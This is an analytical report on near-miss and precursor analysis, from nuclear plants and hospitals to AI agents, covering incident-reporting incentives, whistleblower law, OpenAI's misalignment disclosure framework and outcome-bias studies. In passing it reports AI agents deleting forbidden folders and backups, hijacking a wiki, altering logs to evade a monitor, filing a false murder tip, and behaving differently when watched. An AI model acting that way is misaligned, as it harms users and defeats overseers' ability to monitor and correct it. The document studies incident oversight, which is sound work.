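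The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list dates from 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered cracked nozzles and damage to the head of the reactor vessel. The NRC estimated that these problems, together with possible faults in the emergency cooling, raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000, although there was no accident for an outcome-based system to record.

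How dramatic an event looks is a poor guide to its score. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers two events at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. In March 2024 a transformer caught fire and the reactor shut down automatically. The conditional probability of core damage was 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor. In October an emergency generator failed a routine test. The NRC preliminarily classified that failure as a precursor, although the plant had filed no event report about it. The two kinds of event have different thresholds, so the fire may still have been riskier.

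The models are incomplete. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its models had not captured 30% of the precursors of some importance in the United States between 2000 and 2010. These gaps are a serious problem for anyone who wants a precise probability, but they are also a good reason to study harmless events, which exposed paths to an accident that the experts had left out.

### Heinrich's ratio and the common-cause hypothesis

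Most organisations have no such models and just count minor events. This practice stems largely from the work of Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Later researchers drew similar accident triangles from other data. RRC International's training text *Loss Causation and Incident Investigation* acknowledges that the figures differ from one triangle to another.

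Heinrich also gave safety managers the common-cause hypothesis, the claim that near misses and accidents have the same pattern of causes. Near-miss reporting depends on this hypothesis, because fixing the causes of near misses would do little to prevent accidents that had different causes. Heinrich's ratio does not establish the hypothesis. A factory might record 300 stumbles on a worn floor for every boiler explosion, but replacing the floor would not prevent explosions.

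People who work in safety often assume the hypothesis is true. *Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety* (2018), for instance, states that near misses "will have the same underlying causes as accidents". In her doctoral thesis, *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), Linda Wright reviewed the earlier evidence and concluded that nobody had tested the hypothesis properly, because the debate had confused the severity, frequency and causes of events.

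Wright then worked on such tests with Tjerk van der Schaaf, whose near-miss model for chemical plants separates planned defences from lucky recoveries. In *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (2005), they compared the causes of accidents and near misses at one British railway company. With Dabekaussen, they also examined Dutch cases in which a train had passed a signal at danger. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (2007) reports that accidents and near misses among these cases had the same pattern of causes, which supports the hypothesis.

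Passed signals are a favourable case for this comparison, though. Whether a train that passes a red signal hits anything depends largely on where the other trains are, which has little to do with why the driver missed the signal. When chance decides the outcome, near misses and accidents should have the same causes. The result is weaker evidence about events in which a safeguard prevented harm, because an accident then also requires the safeguard to fail. The comparison can also include only the near misses that somebody recorded.

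*Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) gives a looser version of the hypothesis, in which similar networks of influencing factors may contribute to both harmless and harmful events. This version is easier to satisfy than one that requires a matching pattern of causes, but it would be less useful to an engineer deciding what to repair.

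### When frequent events point away from rare ones

Critics of counting go further and argue that a fall in minor events can mislead, because managers focus on whatever happens most often and don't examine the conditions for a catastrophe. The NRC's data partly support this. The agency identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period of the programme. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Plant operators could have prevented half of the other 72 and still removed less than a fifth of the risk.

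Adding up the probabilities avoids this mistake. If each precursor i had a probability pᵢ of ending in core damage, the sum of the pᵢ approximates the expected number of accidents. Wheatley and colleagues used such sums to estimate accident rates in four regions. They listed the real accidents' contribution separately, so a reader can multiply the remaining rates by the reactor-years and compare the result with what happened.

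| Region | Reactor-years | Accidents expected from precursors | Core-damage accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 1.1 | 1 (Three Mile Island) |
| Northern and Western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, Korea, India | 2,800 | 0.4 | 3 (Fukushima Daiichi) |
| Eastern Europe | 2,300 | 1.1 | 1 (Chernobyl) |

The figures fit well in three regions, but with so few accidents, many other estimates would have fitted too. Outside the United States, the probabilities are rough conversions from an international severity scale. The precursors in the Japanese row implied less than half an accident, but a single tsunami then led to core damage in three reactors. That row leaves out the near miss the tsunami caused at the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant. Analysts could have predicted the accidents from earlier precursors only if the precursors had included similar events, or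 if the analysts had known how likely one external event was to defeat several safeguards at once.

### Carrying the method over to AI agents

The 3/n rule assumes that tasks are independent, but all copies of an AI model share its faults. If a certain kind of folder name causes an agent to ignore an instruction, 10,000 tasks without such a name provide no evidence about that fault. Once such names come into use, many customers could lose files in the same week, much as one tsunami struck several reactors. An agent's memory also links its tasks, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn that bad content stored in one session can steer later ones.

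Safeguards can also be linked. If the 50 reversed deletions all happened at two firms, the vendor has evidence about those firms' backup systems but almost none about its other customers' backups. If a second copy of the same model checks the agent's actions, it may misread the manager's instruction as the agent did, and so fail most often on the tasks where the customer needs it. But a shared fault also makes each precursor more valuable, because one deletion may reveal a fault in every copy, and one repair may fix them all.

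Model updates change the rates, often much faster than a power plant changes. Suppose a new version causes no harm in its first 500 tasks. The upper bound on its harm rate is 3/500, or 60 in 10,000. The earlier 10,000 tasks can't lower that bound unless the new version behaves like the old one. Precursors help because they are more frequent than harm. At the old rate, the reviewer would expect two or three forbidden deletions in 500 tasks. If she finds 15, the rate has clearly risen, though probably no customer has lost anything yet. With a backup that fails once in 100 times, the estimate is now 3 harms in 10,000 instead of 0.5. This assumes that the update left the backup as reliable as before, which may not hold, since the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups along with the database.

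Few vendors could fully model how an agent might cause harm. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests a test that needs no probabilities. Before releasing an advanced system to the public, the developer would write down its argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, whether or not it caused harm. The accounting firm's vendor could do the same. If it had claimed that its agent never deletes a protected folder, a single deletion would disprove the claim even though the backup worked. Like the NRC's models, this method can miss dangers that nobody thought to write down.

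An AI system may behave differently when it is being watched, so its failure rate may be harder to measure by testing than that of a pump in a nuclear plant. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that good behaviour under one form of oversight may not carry over to another with different tools, incentives or monitoring. They offer no measured rates, but the possibility affects both numbers in the calculation. An agent that recognises a test might delete fewer forbidden folders than it would in real use, while a test with some safeguards switched off, like the UK AI Security Institute's, might produce more deletions. The precursor count should therefore come from real use wherever possible.

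The safeguard's failure rate is harder to measure in real use, because safeguards rarely fail there, so someone usually has to test them on purpose. Such a test is probably good enough for a backup, which restores a file the same way whoever deleted it. But a monitor that reads the agent's logs might catch 99 of 100 forbidden deletions that engineers planted in a test and still miss those of an agent that alters its logs, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face case. The reviewer would then also count fewer precursors, so the estimated risk would go down while the real risk went up.

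## Why people and companies report, or stay silent

Any count of precursors leaves out the events that someone noticed but didn't report. A person who sees an AI agent make a harmless mistake usually gains little by reporting it and may risk a reprimand, and a company may risk a lawsuit. A simple model of this decision explains why people and companies report visible harm more readily than near misses, and helps identify the legal protections that could change the decision.

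### A model of the decision

A person or company that knows about an event will report it when

b + dF > c + L

Here b is the benefit of reporting, such as getting a fault fixed. The probability that others discover the event anyway is d, and F is the added penalty for having concealed it, so dF is the expected penalty for silence. The terms that weigh against reporting are c, the effort it takes, and L, the expected legal, career and reputational harm.

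Suppose b = 1, F = 50, c = 1 and L = 10. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If the accounting firm's agent had permanently destroyed the tax records, somebody would almost certainly have found out, so let d be 0.9. The left side is 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46 and the right side is 1 + 10 = 11, so whoever knows about the loss reports it. If a backup reverses the deletion within minutes, d may be only 0.05. The left side then falls to 3.5 while the right side stays at 11, so the person says nothing. If a promise of protection cuts L from 10 to 1, the right side drops to 2 and the same person reports the near miss.

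The two sides are equal when d = (c + L − b)/F. With L at 10, this threshold is 0.2, so people report only events that have more than a 20% chance of becoming known. With L at 1, the threshold is 2%.

Heavier penalties for concealment could achieve the same result, but F would have to rise from 50 to more than 200 before anyone reported an event with a 5% chance of discovery. Because F is multiplied by d, penalties have the least effect on the events that are easiest to hide. Lowering L helps no matter how well hidden the event is. This is the main theoretical case for confidentiality and for safe harbours, which are legal promises to waive or reduce penalties for those who report promptly.

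The model leaves out the fact that discovery would usually bring part of L anyway, since a company caught concealing an event also has to answer for the event itself. If discovery brought all of L, only (1 − d)L would count against reporting. In the near-miss example that is 9.5 instead of 10, which doesn't change the result.

The value of F matters more. No law requires a report of most AI near misses, so concealing one often carries no legal penalty. If F is zero, the chance of discovery no longer affects the result. Even with complete protection (L = 0), b and c are then both 1, so reporting and staying silent come out equal. A voluntary scheme therefore also has to make reporting easy or give people a reason to do it.

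### Employees and their companies

Suppose an engineer at the agent's vendor reads the transcript of the deletion. She would like the fault fixed, and sending a short note to the right team takes little effort. Her L mostly concerns her career, especially if she or her manager set the agent's permissions. Her d is the chance that someone learns she knew, which may be close to zero if thirty people had access to the transcript.

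For the vendor, L includes lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers. The vendor can fix its own agent without telling anyone outside, so it gets most of the benefit whether or not it reports. If it does report, much of the remaining benefit goes to competitors, who can check their own agents for the same fault, and to those competitors' customers. A company may therefore want its staff to report everything internally and still prefer to publish nothing.

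The engineer's options affect the vendor's decision. Suppose ten engineers know about the deletion and each has a 5% chance of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That is twice the 20% threshold in the example, so the vendor would do better to disclose the event. Protecting whistleblowers can lead a company to disclose more even if the law offers it nothing, but it can also lead the company to let fewer engineers see the transcripts.

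The US Justice Department's programme for corporate crime uses this interaction. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the programme offers whistleblowers large awards, while companies get credit only for reporting misconduct the department does not already know about. Each side therefore has a reason to report first. Debevoise also warns that the awards may make it harder for companies to persuade staff to use internal channels. The programme would not help with the deleted folder, because nobody committed a crime.

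Companies do stay silent about events that fall outside the reporting rules. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI officials knew that its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site in spring 2026 and chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki episode fits neither cleanly. F may therefore have looked low to OpenAI until Reuters reported the story.

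### What staff say about reporting

Hospitals have the longest record of asking staff why they don't report. *Reasons for not reporting adverse incidents* (Vincent, Stanhope and Crowley-Murphy, 1999) surveyed doctors and midwives at two British obstetric units about events the units had designated as reportable. Almost all said they would always report a mother's death, but fewer than 40% said they would always report a baby's unexpected admission to special care. Their main reasons for not reporting were fear that junior staff would be blamed, high workload, and a belief that the circumstances or outcome of the case did not warrant a report. In the model, fear of blame is part of L and workload is part of c. Immunity would not change the third reason, because it is a judgement about the event itself.

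*Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans and colleagues, 2006) surveyed doctors and nurses in six South Australian hospitals. Both groups named lack of feedback as a barrier more often than any other (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses). Near misses were among the events they were least likely to report. Lack of feedback lowers b, because people who never hear what happened to their last report have little reason to write another, even if the hospital guarantees complete confidentiality.

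Both studies relied on people's own accounts of what they do or would do, which can be more flattering than the truth. The studies are therefore better evidence about which barriers staff recognise than about how many events go unreported.

Office workers who use AI might also stay silent about its mistakes because reporting one could mean admitting that they broke a rule. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey of 2,400 executives and employees in which 90% of the executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI. But 16% of the employees said they were using AI systems their employer had banned, and more than a third admitted putting confidential or sensitive company information into public AI tools.

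Evidence about staff at the companies that build the most advanced models is thinner. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable asking about it. Another expected that using the official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If that fear is common, a rule against dismissing whistleblowers would remove only part of L, because an employee can seldom prove that she missed a promotion because she reported. The post is part of a campaign for change, though, and a few selected quotations can't show how common the fear is.

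AIWI, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, is running a larger survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and was still collecting responses in June 2026. The survey covers awareness of possible concerns, barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate a concern, and disclosure channels. Its results will need careful reading because respondents select themselves and need not name their employer. AIWI plans to screen out impostors by asking questions that only insiders should be able to answer and by monitoring how people move through the survey, but it promises on the same web page that it collects no metadata. A worried employee might notice the inconsistency, and any channel meant to be both anonymous and credible will have a similar difficulty.

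Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

### What protection exists today

Confidentiality, immunity, legal privilege and whistleblower law each reduce a different part of L.

Confidentiality makes it less likely that a manager or colleague learns who wrote a report. It works poorly in small teams, because if only three engineers ran a test, an account of it may identify its author even without a name. AI staff mostly depend on their employer's promise of confidentiality. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Google described confidentiality protections for reporters in its survey answers, and that its code of conduct forbids retaliation. But Google DeepMind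 had no public whistleblowing policy and had not explained why. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) collects companies' answers, which list managers, lawyers and human resources among the recipients of reports, and in some cases also an independent third party or a public authority. An internal recipient can keep a reporter's name from most of the staff, but only an independent one can keep it from the employer.

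Companies also have some confidentiality, because California exempts individual incident reports from its public records law. The exemption applies only to reports made to the state and does not stop the state from acting on them.

Immunity can protect people who report their own mistakes. American pilots, for example, can often avoid a sanction by promptly reporting an unintentional violation. Rules against retaliation are narrower. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* for staff, dated January 2026, lists retaliation as a form of misconduct. That may protect an engineer from punishment for filing a report, but it does not give her immunity for setting something wrong herself. Companies have no general immunity for reporting AI near misses either. California's SB 53 contains a penalty of up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident, but no safe harbour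 for one that volunteers a lesser event. A penalty of that size is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

Legal privilege keeps certain documents out of court. Under a 2005 federal law, American hospitals can send safety reports to approved organisations, and people suing the hospital generally can't obtain them. AI companies have no equivalent for near misses. They can use the ordinary privilege for communications with lawyers, which protects a request for legal advice but not the underlying facts. A court could usually still obtain an AI agent's transcript, but might not be able to obtain a lawyer's memo about it. Companies therefore have a reason to run investigations through their legal departments and not to publish the findings, since publication can waive the privilege.

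Whistleblower law is AI staff's strongest protection, but it mostly covers reports of wrongdoing. LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out in 2025 comments on a draft state report that California's Labor Code protects public and private employees who report a violation of any law, whether to a government agency or inside the company. An engineer who reports a forbidden but harmless deletion may have no legal violation to report. SB 53 goes somewhat further. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what happens to a report. The updates are a sensible answer to the kind of feedback problem seen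 in hospitals, but few near misses would qualify.

Since August 2026, the EU has protected whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The US has no comparable national protection for people who report AI near misses. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI called for a binding national safety framework that would include whistleblower protections.

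### Is a protected channel operating?

There appears to be no channel in operation that accepts reports of AI near misses from staff across the industry, keeps their names confidential and gives them legal protection. Several existing channels have some of these features.

The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. The tool is meant to find breaches of the AI Act, so it wouldn't cover a near miss that broke no rule. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, a category that excludes most harmless events. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in 2025 that its members would exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Only companies take part in that exchange, so an engineer can't use it to report something her employer would rather keep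 quiet. AIWI accepts encrypted messages but, as a non-profit, can't grant immunity.

OpenAI's policy for staff who raise concerns internally has a separate category for AI safety, according to a review by AIWI. Examples include unsafe model outputs and gaps in red-teaming, so an employee could report a harmless failure without accusing anyone. The company promises to acknowledge a report within two business days, give an update within 30 days, and check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. Subject experts and senior leaders review the concern, and the board's safety committee may also review it. AIWI could not tell whether the experts work for OpenAI.

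Contractors have a less direct route for reporting concerns. OpenAI asks them to go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency, and leaves the employer to pass it on "as appropriate". A contractor who reviews transcripts could be the first person to notice a near miss, but OpenAI might learn of it only after the employer has decided that it matters.

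### OpenAI's framework of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company had often waited to disclose misaligned behaviour until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to the documentation for a new model. It called these earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

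The framework is unusually broad because it covers misalignment whether or not anyone was hurt. If an OpenAI agent deleted a folder it had been told to leave alone, the framework would cover the deletion even if a backup restored everything. OpenAI might not publish a report about it, though, because it does not commit to publishing every unusual output. Published reports are to describe what happened, how OpenAI discovered it, and any harm.

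Any OpenAI employee who flags a case can also ask for its disclosure. The safety and alignment teams review what happened, what remains unknown and whether the event affected anyone outside the company, Gulf News reports, and the same teams decide whether to publish. An employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership, according to the Axios report *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). No one independent of OpenAI makes the decision at any stage.

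OpenAI assigns each case to one of three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Publication target |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | Twelve business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, generally involving third parties | None fixed |

Cases that affected somebody outside OpenAI will thus usually be on the slowest track. Taking more time over them is reasonable, since publishing the details of a break-in before the victim has fixed the vulnerability could invite another. OpenAI may issue an initial notice while it investigates, but Fried and Sabin note that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

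The targets, including the six-day one, do not limit how long a failure can go unnoticed before someone reads the transcript. The earliest of the first six cases dates from October 2025, about eleven months before its publication.

In the model, the framework lowers c for employees by giving them a simple route, and it may raise b, since a flagged case can lead to a public report within days. It does less to reduce L, because the engineer's report goes to colleagues and a published case may embarrass the team that trained the model. For the company, a public promise makes it worse to be caught concealing something, but the promise is voluntary and OpenAI's own staff apply the criteria. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.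 The company is also working on proposals for reporting incidents to the US government.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Two days after OpenAI published its framework, GovAI published a brief by Zaheed Kara with seven recommendations for US states and the EU. He proposes that policymakers should:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents that models cause in training, evaluation and internal use;
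3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of attributing actions to AI agents;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting;
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that the industry shares the lessons.

The first two recommendations would make F apply to many events that companies can now legally keep to themselves. Better attribution and preserved data would raise d, because an investigator could connect an event to a developer months later. The safe harbour would lower L, while visible repairs and shared lessons would raise b. Adopting only the first recommendation would mostly affect events that are likely to be discovered. In the example with L at 10, a new duty with a penalty of 50 still leaves the near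 miss at 3.5 against 11.

The third recommendation could work against the sixth. An independent investigation is more credible than a company's own, but a company has a larger L if it expects a report to bring investigators into its offices. Kara limits the requirement to serious cases. This helps, but a company may not know how serious an event is until someone has investigated it. If the safe harbour covered only fines, a company could still expect its report to supply evidence for private lawsuits.

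### The White House demand

The White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October 2026 to report security incidents immediately and repair the damage, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted visa applications and a false murder tip. TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* dates the demand to 10 October. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the group said that reporting and remedying incidents was a national security duty, not voluntary. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the group, demanded that Anthropic show "immediate and full transparency" to everyone concerned and the public.

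According to the statement, the government would not tolerate late reports, inadequate repairs or a lack of accountability. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the statement did not specify penalties, and UA.News found no description of how the government would check compliance. It seems premature for TRT Haber to treat the demand as the start of mandatory accountability, because a company can't tell from the statement what penalty it would face for concealing an event. The accounts of the statement also don't mention any protection for companies or staff who come forward.

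The demand also treats late reporting as a fault without separating late discovery from concealment. TRT Haber writes that Anthropic hid the false tip for more than two months before telling the police. According to the opinion piece in TechRadar, however, the tip went undetected for 72 days, and RMF24 reports that Anthropic found the incidents in late September. If the last two accounts are right, much of the delay came before Anthropic knew. A penalty based on the time since the event would then punish a company for searching its old transcripts, since every event it found would already be overdue for reporting. A deadline that starts at discovery avoids this but rewards companies that don't look. Lawmakers could combine such a deadline with a duty to search.

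### The dispute over secrecy

Critics of confidential reporting worry most about the people an event affected. If an agent uses stolen credentials to enter a company's servers and leaves without doing damage, the developer may see a near miss, but the company needs to change its passwords. The company won't learn that from a confidential report to a reviewer. In the folder example, the vendor's other customers likewise wouldn't learn that their agents can still delete anything.

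Confidentiality can protect the company as well as the employee. A developer could send every embarrassing event to a confidential scheme and then tell journalists and regulators that it had dealt with them properly. If reports also carried immunity or legal privilege, people with a legitimate claim might lose evidence they needed. A company that chooses which cases to publish can pick the ones that make its models look manageable. For example, outsiders can't calculate a rate from OpenAI's first six reports or check how the company selected them.

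Supporters reply that a scheme can protect identities and still publish its findings. For example, a reviewer could report that an agent with unlimited delete permission ignored an instruction, without naming the office manager or the firm. This answers the concern about lost lessons well, but it helps the affected parties less because they need a direct warning. A scheme can meet that need by requiring the developer to notify them before confidentiality applies.

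The reply is also more convincing for employees than for companies. Thousands of people work in AI, so removing one engineer's name usually hides her. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and an account of agents breaking into a website that hosts AI models would identify the developer to anyone who followed the news. To hide the company, a scheme would have to leave out so much detail that engineers elsewhere might learn little from the report. It may be better to promise secrecy to the person who reports, and to name the company in the published findings but offer it a reduced penalty.

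Selective disclosure needs a different remedy, because hiding names doesn't show which cases a company left out. An independent body could receive every flagged case and publish the total, the number it investigated and the number still open. Outsiders would then know how many flagged cases they had not seen, although the total would exclude any that staff chose not to flag.

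## Experiments on judging decisions by their results

After someone flags a harmless failure, a reviewer has to judge how serious it was. A reviewer who judges by the result will probably dismiss the deleted tax folder because the backup restored it, and the vendor will then learn little more than it would from outcome-based reporting. Psychologists have measured how strongly results influence such judgements by showing people the same decision with different outcomes.

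### The same operation with two endings

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. To demonstrate bias, an experimenter therefore has to give the judge all the relevant information the decision-maker had and then add the result.

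They ran five experiments of this kind with students. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that stopped him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students read two versions of the case, placed well apart, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. They rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

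In medical cases, people may suspect that the doctor knew something more, so a later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty students rated a man's decision to turn down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave it an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although the result of the spin is no evidence about his reasoning.

In the last experiment, students preferred the worse decision-maker. Each of 111 students imagined another student drawing cards for both of them. Each would win $20 for every red card. In one version, the other student drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is a poor one, than after a red card. Of the 29 students who read about two red cards, 13 became more willing to let this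 person choose for them again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two black cards, three became more willing and 12 less.

People showed the bias even when they believed that results should not count. The researchers asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether they should have taken results into account. Seven said no, but as a group those seven still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had favoured the successful decisions.

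Twenty students are too few for a precise estimate. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 adults, each of whom read only one ending. They registered their hypotheses in advance and required participants to answer questions about the case correctly before rating it.

| Experiment | Who chose the operation | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure |
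|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Researchers often report the size of such an effect as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call a d above 0.8 large. In the replication, d was 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. The values in the original study were 0.53 and 0.21, but each student in that study saw both endings, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. An incident reviewer normally sees only one ending, as participants in the replication did.

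Most of the online participants thought the result should count. Only 44 said it probably or definitely should not, and they still rated the successful operation higher (d = 0.64, with a wide margin of error). A company that wants its reviewers to disregard results therefore has to persuade many of them that results are irrelevant, and even those who agree will need more help than an instruction.

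### Anaesthetists reviewing identical care

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested people with relevant expertise rather than students or online volunteers. They had a practical reason to do so, because their larger study of legal claims against anaesthetists depended on independent reviewers to judge whether substandard care had played a part, according to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*.

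One experiment used 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm under anaesthesia, covering eight recognised classes of complication. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. Then 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care in each case as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

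The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

This experiment is the closest of these to incident review, because anaesthetists read case summaries and judged their peers' work. But even the milder version of every case involved an injury, so the study doesn't measure how they would have rated a near miss.

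Doctors do not always judge decisions by their results. When physicians read malpractice cases and said whether the patient should have seen a specialist, changing how the illness had first appeared altered their answers substantially, but changing the outcome hardly did. One possible reason is that the question was about a particular step, whereas a rating of overall care leaves more room for the result to influence the answer. If that is right, reviewers of the deleted folder should have to say whether the agent had permission to delete it before they say how serious the event was.

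### When nothing bad happened

A near miss has a good result, so outcome bias should make people judge it leniently. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found this effect in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss was rated similarly to the successful manager, and both were rated significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

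Dillon and Tinsley then tested how people act after learning of a near miss. In one experiment, all participants saw the same data about failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often than the others, even though the paragraph described times when things had nearly gone wrong.

Some reassurance can be rational, since each harmless task slightly lowers the highest plausible rate of harm. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were simply learning from such evidence, and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The accounting firm's office manager could make the same error. After the backup has restored a third folder, she may still believe that the agent ignores an instruction once in every few hundred tasks, yet feel comfortable enough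 to give it access to the payroll files.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) extended the finding beyond space missions to natural hazards in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. A press release on Newswise reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss with a flood or a possible hurricane.

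### Resilient and vulnerable near misses

Near misses sometimes alarm people instead of reassuring them. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) explains the difference by how people interpret the event. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss) conclude that the system can cope, so they take more risk. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss) conclude that the system is fragile and are more likely to take precautions.

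The same near miss can reassure people or alarm them. One example in Dillon's *Close encounters* is a house that survives a mudslide only because of where some trees happen to stand. The owner may think the house is well placed, or may notice that a slightly different slide would have destroyed it. Dillon reports that people lean towards the second view when they are given details of the harm an event could have caused. She believes these details change how bad people expect a disaster to be, not how likely they think it is. If so, a safety bulletin that gives only a failure rate may have little effect on readers who have just had a lucky escape.

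People also differ in which interpretation they tend toward. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire that measures this tendency, developed with 298 online respondents. Scores on the questionnaire predicted how people would respond to a near-miss scenario. Two reviewers could therefore read the same transcript and disagree about how urgent it is for reasons unrelated to the agent.

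According to a commentary from AIHA, an American association for workplace health and safety, the research is "unequivocal" that people find near misses reassuring more often than alarming. That seems too strong, because much of the evidence comes from one small group of researchers using written scenarios. In that work, Tinsley and colleagues define near misses as good outcomes that depended on chance, and they exclude last-minute rescues. A folder restored from a backup, by contrast, is some evidence of resilience, but only the backup's.

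### Having to justify the process

A company can also try to improve judgement by changing what people must answer for. Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a decision, and outcome accountability means having to answer for how it turned out. Both describe what is expected of the person deciding, while process-focused review describes what a reviewer examines. Such a review still holds engineers to process accountability for the choices it covers.

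Early results favoured process accountability. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, studied people's tendency to put more money into a failing choice they had made themselves. Participants who expected to be judged on their decision process committed less to the failing option than those who expected to be judged on the outcome.

Later work found limits to this advantage. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people predicted a quantity from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgements when each clue simply added to or subtracted from the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Reading a transcript is probably more like the harder task, because an instruction from twenty minutes earlier can determine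 whether deleting a folder is routine or forbidden.

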